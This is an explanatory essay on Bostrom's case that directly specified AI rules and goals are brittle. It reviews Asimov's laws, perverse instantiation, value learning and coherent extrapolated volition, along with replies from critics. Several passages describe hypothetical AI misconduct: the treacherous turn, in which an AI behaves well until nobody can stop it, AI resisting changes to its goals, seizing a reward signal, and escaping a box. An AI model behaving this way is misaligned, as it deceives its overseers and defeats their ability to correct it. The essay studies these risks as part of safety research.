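# Direct specification of AI motivations and Bostrom's case that it is brittle

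## What is direct specification, and where does it stand among the ways to control an AI?

Direct specification is a proposed way to make a very capable AI safe. Its designers explicitly state the rules it should follow or the values it should promote, and build it to act on them. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) calls direct specification the most straightforward approach to controlling an AI, but argues that the obstacles to it may be insurmountable. He is writing about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. Whether a set of rules would be adequate for a simpler machine, such as a warehouse robot, is a much easier question.

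### The control problem

Bostrom describes two risks for a sponsor who pays a team to build a superintelligence. The first is that the team might not serve the sponsor's interests. Employers often face this problem with employees, and background checks, audits and independent monitors partly address it. The second is that the AI might act against the people who built it. Bostrom calls this the control problem and thinks it needs new techniques.

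Engineers normally learn whether a new technology is safe by trying it on a small scale. Bostrom argues that this method fails for a system that can plan strategically. Such a system may behave well while it is weak, because good behaviour gets it released, and then act differently once nobody can stop it. He calls this a treacherous turn. If he is right, a good track record is poor evidence of safety, and the builders need a working safeguard before the first system becomes superintelligent.

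Bostrom sorts safeguards into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do. Its builders might confine it to a sealed computer with a few approved output channels (boxing), give it incentives to cooperate, restrict its intelligence or information (stunting), or install tripwires that shut it down when a test finds dangerous activity. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants to do by choosing or forming its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake.

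Bostrom treats capability control as a short-term measure. He thinks people will eventually want to select the AI's motivations (chapter 12, p. 185 of the hardback, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 20*). One reason is that a boxed or stunted AI is safer because it can do less, which also makes it less useful. Designers may also miss holes in a restraint. In Bostrom's example, a computer with no robot arms might still generate radio waves by shuffling the electrons in its own circuits. A metal cage would block them, but somebody has to think of it first. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide from the same reading group, adds that restraining one AI doesn't stop a less careful team from building an unrestrained one. The guide also reasonably allows that this may be too gloomy, since a restrained AI might do enough useful work to bring about a more stable situation.

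*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) goes further and offers a proof that strict containment is impossible. Suppose a test could correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people. We could then write a program that runs an arbitrary computation and, if it finishes, does something harmful. This program harms people exactly when the computation finishes, so the test would reveal whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do that for all cases.

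The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It shows that no test can work on every possible program, whereas a team needs to verify only the one it designed. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that existing verification methods handle only restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. This suggests that containment is hard but doesn't show that it is impossible. The same reasoning also rules out a test for whether any given program will act on good motives, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer motivation selection to containment.

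### Four ways to choose an AI's motives

Bostrom lists four kinds of motivation selection:

- Direct specification: the designers explicitly write out the rules or values. The usual example is Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.
- Domesticity: the designers give the AI goals that limit the scope of its ambitions and activities. An "oracle" that wants only to answer people's questions would be one case.
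- Indirect normativity: the designers specify a process or criterion by which the AI is to find the right standard, instead of stating the standard. They might tell it to achieve whatever we would have wished it to achieve after long, hard thought.
- Augmentation: the designers start with a system whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human brain, and raise its intelligence.

The categories overlap. Domesticity describes the content of a goal, and designers could write that content down directly. Indirect normativity, like direct specification, can take the form of rules or of a value to maximise. Augmentation is available only to people who reach superintelligence starting from brains or organisations, not to those who build an AI from scratch. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, adds that it might magnify the starting mind's flaws, so the character of that mind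 matters a great deal. Anyone who builds an AI from scratch and wants it to act freely in the world has to choose between stating the standard it should follow and stating a way to find that standard.

### Rules to follow, or a value to maximise

Direct specification itself comes in a rule-based and a consequentialist version. A rule-based specification lists what the AI must and must not do. A consequentialist specification names something valuable and has the AI bring about as much of it as possible, by whatever means work best. Bostrom's example is the goal of maximising the expected balance of pleasure over pain in the world. Formally, the designers supply a utility function U, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how good it is, and the AI picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

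EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the AI does *a*.

Someone who writes rules for an AI has to foresee the situations it will face, and where no rule applies, the AI needs another basis for choosing. A utility function U leaves no such gaps because it ranks every outcome, but the AI will pursue the wrong outcomes if U assigns them high values.

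Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, distinguish rules inside an AI's goals from rules that designers add outside them. An AI with other goals will treat an outside rule as an obstacle, and a capable enough one could delete the code that contains it or build a new machine without it. So a prohibition counts as motivation selection only if obeying it is one of the AI's goals.

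### Asimov's laws

Asimov's three laws, in paraphrase, run as follows:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. It must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov worked out his laws of robotics in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell, according to Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), and first published them in the 1942 story "Runaround". Bostrom remarks that Asimov probably devised the laws precisely so that they would fail in interesting ways and give him plots. Asimov's recollections, which Clarke gathers, only partly support this. He was tired of stories in which a robot destroys its creator, and he wanted robots that were plainly machines designed by engineers. But he also wrote, with some relief, that the laws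 had "just enough ambiguity" to provide new stories.

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium that they need to stay alive. They gave the order casually, so it drives the robot only weakly, and the manufacturer has given this expensive model an unusually strong drive to protect itself. There is a danger near the selenium pool, and the robot's drive to retreat grows as it gets closer. At the distance where this drive balances the order, the robot circles the pool, neither fetching the selenium nor coming home. One of the men finally breaks the deadlock by walking into mortal danger, which triggers the First Law and overrides everything else.

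The robot gets stuck because its brain represents the three laws as pulls of varying strength, so a strong pull from a lower law can match a weak pull from a higher one. If the brain followed the laws as written, the Second Law would outrank the Third and the robot would obey. This problem is separate from vague wording, because even a clear rule has to be implemented in machinery, and the machinery may not match the rule.

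Asimov kept revising the laws. Read strictly, the First Law requires a robot to protect one person even when the survival of humanity is at stake. In his 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, he therefore placed a Zeroth Law above the rest: a robot must not injure humanity or, by failing to act, let humanity come to harm. This closed the gap, but "humanity" is even harder to define than "human being". A human character objects that humanity is an abstraction, and that nobody can point to an injury to it as they could to an injured person. Clarke notes that the revision also made the robots more paternalistic, since they now had to judge what was good for everyone.

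Alfonseca and colleagues point out that any scheme like Asimov's assumes that programmers are willing and able to install the laws, and that the AI cannot free itself from them. Bostrom's criticism is aimed mostly at the assumption that programmers are able to install the laws.

### Proposals and warnings before Bostrom

The worry is older than Bostrom's book. In 1984 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that we expose ourselves to accidents when we let a servant choose how to achieve our goals, and that those goals are ambiguous even to us. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the passage.

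Some people who saw the trouble with laws proposed to build in a goal instead. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002), Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that every system of laws has ambiguities that only an intelligent judge can settle. He saw no safeguard in letting machines judge their own cases, and he expected the complexity to overwhelm human judges. He wanted human happiness to reinforce a machine's behaviour instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values. He foresaw some of the problems, including that a machine that cared about average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he asked for something closer to a mother's concern for each of her children.

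This is only partly a direct specification, because the designer picks and fixes the goal but a learning program supplies its definition from examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals since 2001, thought the definition was where it would go wrong. In a 2006 draft chapter, and again in the essay *Magical Categories*, he suggested that an AI built on a 2001 version of Hibbard's proposal might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, which would fit the learned pattern without making anyone happy.

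Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. He had a point about the framework, but the main worry remains, because a fixed detector of happiness is a stand-in for happiness whatever algorithm produced it, and a powerful AI could satisfy the stand-in without making anyone happy. Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard in a mailing-list message that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that Hibbard was the one who had published his.

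In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as an alternative to writing the values down. Under this proposal, an AI would do what humanity would wish if people knew more and had thought longer.

Muehlhauser and Helm, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gathered these worries into a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a set of consistent moral principles that it will permanently enforce throughout the universe. It has enormous power and takes every word literally. If told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it may find it easier to rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm call such cases intuition pumps and concede that they have not shown every moral theory to fail. They rely on a long run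 of failures among the theories they tried, and on evidence from psychology that people are poor judges of what they want. They recommended idealised preferences of the kind Yudkowsky had proposed. Bostrom, who thanks both Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in his acknowledgements, moved in the same direction two years later.

### The exception for modest goals

Bostrom thinks direct specification might still be feasible for telling a superintelligence how to behave in one narrow situation. Doing the same for the world at large would mean settling every trade-off in every situation that could arise. Designers therefore have a better chance of specifying a domesticity goal, which limits the AI to a small scale, a narrow context and a few kinds of action.

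Even an oracle can be dangerous if its only goal is to give the most accurate answers possible, because that goal gives it a reason to seize resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the Solar System and the people in it into computing hardware to do so. An oracle might also arrange for people to ask it easy questions. Bostrom therefore suggests combining the goal of answering correctly with the goal of minimising its impact on the world, except for effects that follow incidentally from giving accurate and non-manipulative answers.

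One reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 14* was surprised by this optimism, because Bostrom had already argued that even modest goals can lead an AI to use more and more resources. An AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. If it puts the probability of success at *p*, and one more recount would raise this by a tiny amount ε, then stopping is worth *p* and recounting is worth *p* + ε. So it recounts, and then builds more hardware to check its counting. But if a recount has impact *I* and the goal subtracts λ*I* for it, where λ sets how heavily impact weighs, the AI does better to stop once ε is smaller than λ*I*. The reader's objection therefore applies to goals that are merely small, but not to those that also penalise side effects, provided the penalty measures the right thing.

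This proviso is demanding because, as Bostrom says, the measure has to agree with our own standards for what counts as a large or small impact. Danaher calls this a significant engineering challenge. A measure that counted displaced matter would rate a sandstorm as a larger impact than an assassination. To get the measure right, designers would have to specify which changes people object to, so they would still face part of the original problem, though not all of it. Bostrom would also keep such an AI in a physical box. If it found a way out, its goal would give it no reason to leave, and if the goal turned out to be flawed, the box would still contain it.

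## Why does Bostrom think that written rules and written goals both fail?

Bostrom sees two separate difficulties. The designers have to work out which rules or values they want the AI to follow, and then express them in computer code. Solving one difficulty would not solve the other. For example, excellent programmers might faithfully encode a goal that nobody should want.

He doesn't number his steps, but the passages on pages 139–140 and 185–187 of the hardback fit together roughly like this:

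1. An AI that acts freely in the world will meet more situations than anyone can list, so its designers have to give it a general rule or formula.
2. The formula has to capture what they want, and people don't know in enough detail what they want.
3. It also has to consist of terms that a programming language contains, and "harm" and "happiness" aren't among them.
4. A small mistake in either respect could have catastrophic results once a superintelligence acts on it.
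5. The designers probably won't be able to correct the mistake afterwards.
6. So they have to get the formula right the first time, which is probably beyond them.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the later steps need more support. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so the board has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and a programmer could store a good move for each. Bostrom points out that this stops being feasible for anything much more complicated.

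### Trying to write down the First Law

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm people by action or inaction. Bostrom asks how a programmer should interpret this, and one possible reading is that the robot should minimise the probability that any human comes to harm. On that reading, the Second and Third Laws would never affect what the robot does, because it can always do something that changes this probability by at least a microscopic amount. Suppose someone orders it to make coffee. It could check the wiring instead and reduce the chance of a fire by one in a billion. The First Law outranks the order, so the robot checks the wiring and then looks for something else to check.

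The robot's designers could let it ignore risks below, say, one in a million, but a robot that took a million independent risks of about that size would have a 63% chance of hurting somebody, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63. They could cap the total risk instead, but they would then have to choose the cap, the period it covers and the number of people it covers.

The clause about inaction causes more trouble. People come to harm all the time, and Danaher suggests in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* that a superintelligent robot might decide that it is safest to put everyone into an artificial coma. We could define "harm" to include comas, but Danaher answers that one more exception doesn't rule out the other readings that nobody has thought of yet.

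Bostrom also asks how a robot should weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many. An invented example shows why the wording matters. A robot must choose between two acts:

- Act X has a 50% chance of harming 2 people.
- Act Y has a 0.001% chance of harming 200,000 people.

If the rule is to minimise the chance of harming anyone, the robot should choose Y, because 0.001% is far less than 50%. If the rule is to minimise the expected number of people harmed, it should choose X, because that number is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for X and 0.00001 × 200,000 = 2 for Y. Both rules are sensible readings of the First Law, and a programmer has to pick one even though the law's text gives no reason to prefer either.

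Designers must also decide what counts as "harm" and whom the law protects from it. How should physical pain weigh against ugly architecture or social injustice? Does stopping a sadist from tormenting his victim harm the sadist? Who counts as a human being, and why does the law leave out animals and digital minds (minds that run as computer programs)? Nearly everyone would want the robot to stop the sadist, so the designers mainly have to remember to write that down. But people disagree about how much animals matter, and better drafting won't settle that. Designers can also answer such a question without noticing, since defining "human being" by biology excludes digital minds whether or not they thought about them.

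Bostrom sums up the problem by quoting Bertrand Russell, who worked for years on the foundations of mathematics and said that everything is "vague to a degree you do not realize" until you try to make it precise.

Bostrom considers a legal system perhaps the closest thing we have to a rule set for a superintelligence, but he thinks human laws work, despite being vague, for reasons that wouldn't carry over to an AI. Laws developed through long trial and error, they govern societies that change fairly slowly, and legislators can revise them. Above all, judges and juries apply common sense. For example, no sensible judge would fine an ambulance crew under a bylaw that bans vehicles from a park. An AI's rules would have to cover a much wider range of circumstances and be right on the first implementation, which he calls "probably humanly impossible".

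In an endnote, he adds that philosophers have done little better with moral rules. Some have spent whole careers formulating systems of duties, and new cases still force them to revise those systems. His example is the trolley problems, thought experiments about when it is permissible to let one person die, or to kill one, to save several.

### Trying to write down a goal

A single goal avoids conflicts between rules, and the goal of maximising pleasure over pain looks very simple. As a utility function it might look like this, where *w* is a possible world and the sum runs over every mind in it:

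U(*w*) = Σ (pleasure − pain)

Adding up pleasure and subtracting pain takes one line of code, but telling the machine how to recognise them is hard. Bostrom thinks that even a correct account in English might require solving old problems in the philosophy of mind, and someone would then have to translate that account into a programming language.

In his chapter on acquiring values, Bostrom explains why the translation is hard. He imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" as a built-in term, so the programmer must define it. Defining it with other human concepts, such as enjoyment or human nature, is not enough, because those terms need definitions too. The definition must ultimately be written in primitives, the basic elements of the language, such as mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

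Bostrom suggests that people underestimate this difficulty because they don't notice how complex their own values are. He compares this with sight. Finding the pepper jar in the kitchen feels effortless, but the brain has to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from noisy nerve signals. Explicit coding might work if our goals were extraordinarily simple, for example if we wanted a machine to calculate the digits of pi and didn't care what else happened as a result.

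Muehlhauser and Helm tried the exercise with a definition from neuroscience. On one account, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. An AI built to maximise this gloss in humans could use drugs or surgery to add as much of it as possible to everything people feel, or to a single experience that is easy to supply. If the designers defined pleasure more broadly, as anything that works as a reward signal, the AI could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its signal to the highest number it can.

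A powerful AI can turn a slight error in such a definition into a total loss. Suppose a certain pattern of activity accompanies conscious pleasure in every brain studied so far, and the designers define pleasure as that pattern. Their definition would give the right answer in every case they could check. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer could run either one conscious mind with the pattern or a thousand copies of the pattern without a conscious mind. The copies contain a thousand times as much pleasure by the designers' definition, so the AI makes copies everywhere.

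Bostrom describes how such an AI might reduce the computation it needs. It could leave out memory, perception and language, simulate minds coarsely, reuse stored answers instead of repeating computations, or have many minds share the same machinery. If its test for pleasure is wrong, one of these shortcuts might remove whatever made the experience worth having, and the AI would fill the universe with unconscious and worthless computation.

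### Perverse instantiation

Even a correct definition would not be enough, because an AI could satisfy its stated goal in a way that defeats what the programmers intended. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation". If the goal is to make us smile, the AI could paralyse our facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with those muscles directly, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

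So they might try "make us happy" instead. Bostrom grants, for the sake of argument, that they have managed to code the concept of happiness. The AI might then put electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. Or it might upload our minds to computers, give them the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of bliss and replay it forever. This would meet the goal better than the electrodes, because it would give us far more pleasure, provided the resulting minds still counted as "us".

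This example is stronger than the one about unconscious computation because the problem remains even if happiness is defined perfectly. People on an endless loop of bliss really would be happy. Most of us would still reject it, because we also want friends, achievements, variety and some contact with reality, and the goal left those out. The AI might know that its programmers meant something else, but Bostrom's point is that its goal is still the one they wrote.

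Bostrom adds that even if we think as hard as we can and find no perverse instantiation of a goal, we should still worry that a superintelligence would find one. This is reasonable advice for someone about to switch on a superintelligence, but it is a weak argument that every goal has such a flaw, because no amount of unsuccessful searching could count against that claim.

### What the argument assumes

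The examples depend on the optimiser being very powerful, the code being taken literally and nobody making corrections later. Muehlhauser and Helm made the same assumptions in their genie story.

If the AI didn't push its goal to the limit, a flawed definition of pleasure might do only limited damage. Bostrom considers an AI that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of making a million paperclips, instead of searching for the best plan. He argues that nothing guarantees it will choose a modest one. The first plan it thinks of might be the one that maximises the probability of success, which would involve building many factories and much checking equipment. This is a fair warning, but a weaker claim than the one about maximisers, because Bostrom has shown only that this AI could behave disastrously. He also allows that there may be better ways to build such a system.

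Bostrom gives more support to the assumption that nobody can correct the goal later. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing it, since with a new goal it would do less to achieve its current one. Tests may not reveal the flaw in time, either. In one of his examples, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, the best way to do this is to answer questions helpfully, be charming and make money. Its performance keeps improving until it is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Until then, an AI with a good goal and one with a bad goal would behave in much the same way.

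Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, thinks correction would be easy to arrange. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2015, he proposes that engineers place a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power when it receives a signal. This would help with flaws that show up early, but it wouldn't help the sponsor, who has no reason to send the signal until it is too late. So the assumption is most convincing for flaws that stay hidden until the AI is powerful, and it is unclear how many do.

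Bostrom's conclusions are more cautious than his examples. He writes that the obstacles to direct specification "may be insuperable" and that explicit coding "appears to be hopelessly out of reach", but he limits the second claim to a superintelligence that acts freely in the world to promote some plausible human value. He concedes in an endnote that better software engineering could just conceivably overcome the difficulty. A programmer can already build a webcam program that counts faces by combining specialists' libraries that they couldn't have written themselves. Perhaps future programmers will have libraries for much harder concepts.

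### How much do the failures prove?

Muehlhauser and Helm argue more generally that moral theories, like definitions of knowledge, keep meeting counterexamples. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier found counterexamples to the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and every definition since then has met counterexamples too. In ethics, if only pleasure matters, I ought to plug myself into a machine that stimulates it. On a strict theory of duty, I might have to walk past the victim of a car crash to keep a promise to meet you for lunch. Even a single rule can conflict with itself, as when a robot must never harm anyone but every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone.

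People who accept one of these theories usually refuse to follow it that far. Danaher calls this the counterexample problem and gives the example of killing one person so that surgeons can use the organs to save five. Most of us recoil from this because of intuitions we share, but an AI that had only the theory might not recoil.

The argument doesn't rule out a successful theory that nobody has proposed yet. It also counts every counterexample as a failure, though some are much worse than others. For example, an AI that kept its lunch appointments too strictly would be a bad AI, but it wouldn't cause human extinction.

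Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on the book, suggests in *Superintelligence 14* that the examples of smiling faces and paperclips show only that a few people, spending a little time, haven't produced a watertight specification. She asks whether a thousand researchers could do better in a decade, since the millionth most obvious attempt might be much better than the first twenty.

One reply is that philosophers have spent far longer than that on ethics without reaching agreement, though this is only modest evidence, because most of them were trying to find out which theory is true and few were drafting a standard that a machine could safely follow. *Superintelligence 14* mentions a better reply, the thesis that value is fragile. On this view, a specification that is very nearly right may still be almost worthless, like a phone number with one wrong digit. Suppose a good world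 has ten ingredients and the designers forget one. They lose about a tenth of the value if the ingredients add up, but all of it if the ingredients multiply, because a single zero makes the total zero. The bliss loop suggests that at least some ingredients multiply, but according to the guide, how far this holds is controversial.

The thousand researchers would also have trouble knowing when they had finished. Bostrom remarks that convincing yourself you have found a solution is much easier than finding one. They could spend years criticizing each other's drafts, which would surely remove many errors, but the decisive test would come only when a superintelligence acted on the final version. Grace is right that the failures so far don't show that the task is impossible. But Bostrom's case depends more on the fragility of value and the lack of a safe test than on the number of bad goals he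 can list.

### Would a lower standard do?

Davis questions whether we need a complete account of human values. He would be satisfied with a minimum standard that keeps an AI from exterminating or enslaving us. He proposes choosing a collection of admirable people who are now dead and telling the AI, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." They have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their preferences. It would learn about them from their biographies. He admits that this needs an AI with a very powerful understanding, but says the same is true of all Bostrom's solutions.

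The proposal has two advantages over the First Law. It doesn't order the AI to prevent every harm, so it gives the AI no reason to put everyone into a coma, and Davis's dead exemplars would presumably have disapproved of that. It also doesn't need to settle every moral dispute, as long as the people on the list agree about the worst acts. Someone still has to choose the list, and it isn't obvious what people from the past would have thought of digital minds. But an imperfect list might be good enough to set a minimum standard.

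Davis also attacks the argument from primitives. He compares it with arguments from the 1960s that machines could never be intelligent because all they do is manipulate registers. Everything a computer does is done by manipulating registers, and that would include the intelligence Bostrom assumes it will have. The comparison with sight has the same weakness, since AI researchers would presumably have solved computer vision by the time they built such a machine. Davis thinks that understanding ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. A machine would need that understanding to follow a story, and certainly to manipulate people as skilfully as Bostrom fears. Once it understands our morality, he sees no great technical difficulty in getting it to comply.

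*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from MIRI, where Muehlhauser and Helm worked, gives the fullest answer. An AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Engineers can tell whether a vision program is improving, but people disagree about what progress in ethics would look like. A failure in ethics also needn't make the system less powerful, so nothing forces its builders to fix it.

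MIRI then considers when programmers should give the AI Davis's instruction, using Gandhi as the admirable dead person. If they install the goal before the AI is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code. If they wait until it understands those words, they need an earlier safeguard to ensure that it accepts the new goal and answers honestly about what Gandhi would have wanted. Bostrom likewise argues that by the time an AI can easily understand our intentions, it may resist our attempts to change its goals.

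Davis is right that the argument from primitives proves little by itself. It matters only in combination with this problem of timing, because programmers who must fix the AI's goal now can't use a concept that it learns later. Davis's minimum standard does weaken the claim that designers must capture everything people value, but it is hardly a direct specification. It specifies whose disapproval the AI should consult and leaves the AI to work out which acts are forbidden, which is close to the indirect approach that Bostrom recommends.

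## What does Bostrom prefer, and does it escape the same difficulty?

Bostrom separates the question of how to load a value, which means getting an AI to pursue it as a final goal, from the question of which value to load. For the first, which he discusses in chapter 12 of his book, he finds value learning the most attractive method. For the second, discussed in chapter 13, he recommends indirect normativity. A team could solve one problem without the other, for example by using a perfect method to install a terrible goal, or by knowing exactly which goal it wants but having no way to install it.

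### Learning a value instead of writing it down

One way around the problem of timing is what Bostrom calls motivational scaffolding, which means giving the AI a temporary goal and replacing it with the real one once the AI can represent human concepts. But the AI might resist the replacement, as it would any other change to its final goals. Training by reward has a different flaw, which is that a clever enough AI that wants as much reward as possible could take over the reward signal and would then no longer need to please anyone.

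Value learning gives the AI one goal that never changes. In Bostrom's example, we write some values in a letter, seal it in an envelope, and build an AI whose goal is to realise whatever values the letter describes. The AI doesn't know what those values are, but it can guess from what it has seen of people and their writing. It would think a letter about preventing needless suffering far more likely than one about covering every lake with plastic bags. As it learns more, it revises its beliefs about what the goal requires.

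This AI has a reason to find out what the letter says, because it can pursue almost any goal better once it knows what the goal is. It also has a reason to avoid irreversible acts. Turning the planet into computer hardware would help with many goals, but if the letter turned out to mention human welfare, the AI would have destroyed what it was meant to promote.

Bostrom puts this into a formula that builds on a proposal by Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*. The AI gives every available act *y* a score and performs the act with the highest one:

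Score(*y*) = Σ_w P(*w* | *E*, *y*) × ( Σ_U U(*w*) × P(V(U) | *w*) )

- *w* is a possible world, and the first sum runs over all of them.
- *E* is the AI's evidence so far, and P(*w* | *E*, *y*) is the probability that *w* is the actual world, given that evidence and supposing the AI does *y*.
- U is a candidate utility function, U(*w*) is the number it assigns to *w*, and the second sum runs over all the candidates.
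- V is the value criterion, the standard that picks out the right utility function. V(U) is the proposition that U meets it, for example that U matches the letter in the envelope. P(V(U) | *w*) is the probability of that proposition if *w* is the actual world.

An invented example shows how the formula produces caution. Suppose there are two candidates, U1 and U2, and the outcome of each act is certain, so we can ignore the first sum.

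| | Score on U1 | Score on U2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic act | 100 | −1000 |
| Cautious act | 60 | 50 |

An AI given only U1 would choose the drastic act. An AI that assigns 90% probability to U1 and 10% to U2 expects a utility of −10 from the drastic act (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1000) and 59 from the cautious act (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50), so it chooses the cautious act. If it could ask which function is right before acting, it would expect 95 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50), so it should be willing to give up as much as 36 (95 − 59) to find out.

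The AI stops choosing the cautious act once it is more than about 96% sure of U1. At 97%, the drastic act scores 67 and the cautious one 59.7. That is fine if U1 is what people want. But if the programmers got V wrong and it favours U1 by mistake, more evidence makes the AI more confident in the wrong function, so it becomes less cautious as it learns more.

The result also depends on how the two functions are scaled. Dividing U2's numbers by ten wouldn't change how an AI with U2 alone behaves. But at 90% confidence in U1, the drastic act now scores 80 and the cautious one 54.5, so the AI acts drastically. Bostrom notes in an endnote that comparing and averaging utilities is problematic in general. Somebody has to choose the scale, and learning more about which function is right won't determine it.

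### Pointing at the envelope

Bostrom acknowledges that the formula leaves V undefined. Even the letter is hard to refer to. If the goal mentions only a certain piece of paper, the AI could replace the text with an easier goal, such as that every integer have a larger one. So the goal must refer to the letter as it was at a particular time, which requires the programmers to define time. If they define it by the movements of a clock, the AI can move the clock's hands. In practice there wouldn't be a letter, and the AI would have to infer the values from something like human brains.

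A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 20* saw the same weakness in Davis's plan to have an AI avoid whatever certain admirable dead people would have disapproved of. If the programmers identify those people as the ones described in certain books, the AI could rewrite the books. Another reader answered that the goal should be about the people themselves, not records of them, and that there is no particular reason to think such a goal impossible. I think Bostrom would agree with both readers.

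 The second reader is right that such a goal may well be possible, but nobody has yet worked out how to write it.

The programmers also have to install V while the AI is still immature, and its concepts will change as it develops. It might discover that its early ideas about persons or values were confused, much as scientists sometimes discover that a theory's basic terms don't refer to anything. After such changes, V must still pick out roughly what the programmers meant. Bostrom says that how to achieve this is an open question.

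Bostrom describes an early attempt by Yudkowsky in which the AI's goal is to bring about a property F. At first the AI knows little about F except that programmers who talk about "friendliness" are probably trying to describe it. It treats what they tell it as evidence about F, not as a definition. If a programmer makes a typing error, the AI should work out what they meant and correct it, whereas an AI with a directly specified goal would pursue the goal as mistyped. This is an advantage, but it depends on the AI caring about what the programmers meant, which they have to build in.

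Another proposal, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, tries to define V as the utility function that a particular person, specified by a mathematical description of their brain, would eventually write down if they were in a room with a computer of unlimited power. Nobody has to calculate what the person would write, because the AI can estimate it as it would estimate anything else. Bostrom also mentions a "Hail Mary" approach, in which our AI does what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want it to do, in the hope that some of them share our values. He calls both ideas half-baked, and observes that the Hail Mary would fail if every civilisation relied on it, since at least one has to solve the problem without it.

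Bostrom concludes on page 201 that value learning is a research programme rather than an available technique. He thinks it might be the best solution to the value-loading problem if it worked.

### Why not load the values we have?

Even if we solved the loading problem and could give a superintelligence any goal, Bostrom would advise against writing down our present values, because some of them are probably wrong and the AI would make them permanent. People in medieval Europe thought it respectable to watch a prisoner being tortured to death, and slavery was legal in the American South a little over 150 years ago. He sees no reason to think our generation is the first without serious moral errors.

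Philosophers can't supply the answer either. In a 2009 survey that Bostrom cites, 25.9% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards deontology (ethics based on duties), 23.6% consequentialism and 18.2% virtue ethics. No theory had a majority, so he infers that most philosophers must be wrong.

Picking the right theory would not be enough, because even a simple one leaves many questions open. If only pleasure and pain matter, we would still have to decide whether two exact copies of a happy brain contain twice as much pleasure as one, how to weigh intensity against duration, and how to treat tiny chances of enormous pleasures. If there were ten such questions and we had an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Not every wrong answer would be a disaster, but Bostrom thinks any of them could be.

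Bostrom therefore proposes a principle of epistemic deference. A superintelligence's beliefs are more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. Indirect normativity applies this principle to the choice of the AI's values.

Davis finds this unnecessary and dangerous. In a passage that *Superintelligence 20* quotes, he says he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that considers for itself what is moral. He says the second might conclude that humans are vermin and that some worthier species should replace us. Even if the true moral theory supported that conclusion, he thinks we would be entitled to resist it.

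The research group Forethought raised a separate concern on its podcast ForeCast that we might not be able to tell whether an AI is better at philosophy than we are. We can check a superhuman chess player by watching it win, but philosophy beyond our own competence is hard to evaluate. If we rejected every moral conclusion that struck us as weird, we might lock in something mediocre. Deference is therefore much easier to justify on questions where we can check some of the answers.

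### Coherent extrapolated volition

Bostrom's main example of indirect normativity is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Besides knowing more and having thought longer, the people whose wishes the AI follows are to be "more the people we wished we were" and to have "grown up farther together". Several further conditions limit when the AI may act:

- It acts on a wish only if it can predict with fair confidence that we would have it.
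- It acts only where people's idealised wishes broadly agree, and it needs less agreement to prevent a particular outcome than to steer everyone towards one.
- Our wishes about our wishes count too. An alcoholic who wants a drink may also want not to want it, and may prefer the AI to give the craving no weight.

One objection is that nobody could know what humanity would wish under such conditions. Bostrom answers that we can make some sensible guesses. For example, we would more likely wish for people to have rich and happy lives than for everyone to sit in a dark room in pain. A superintelligence could start from guesses like these and improve them.

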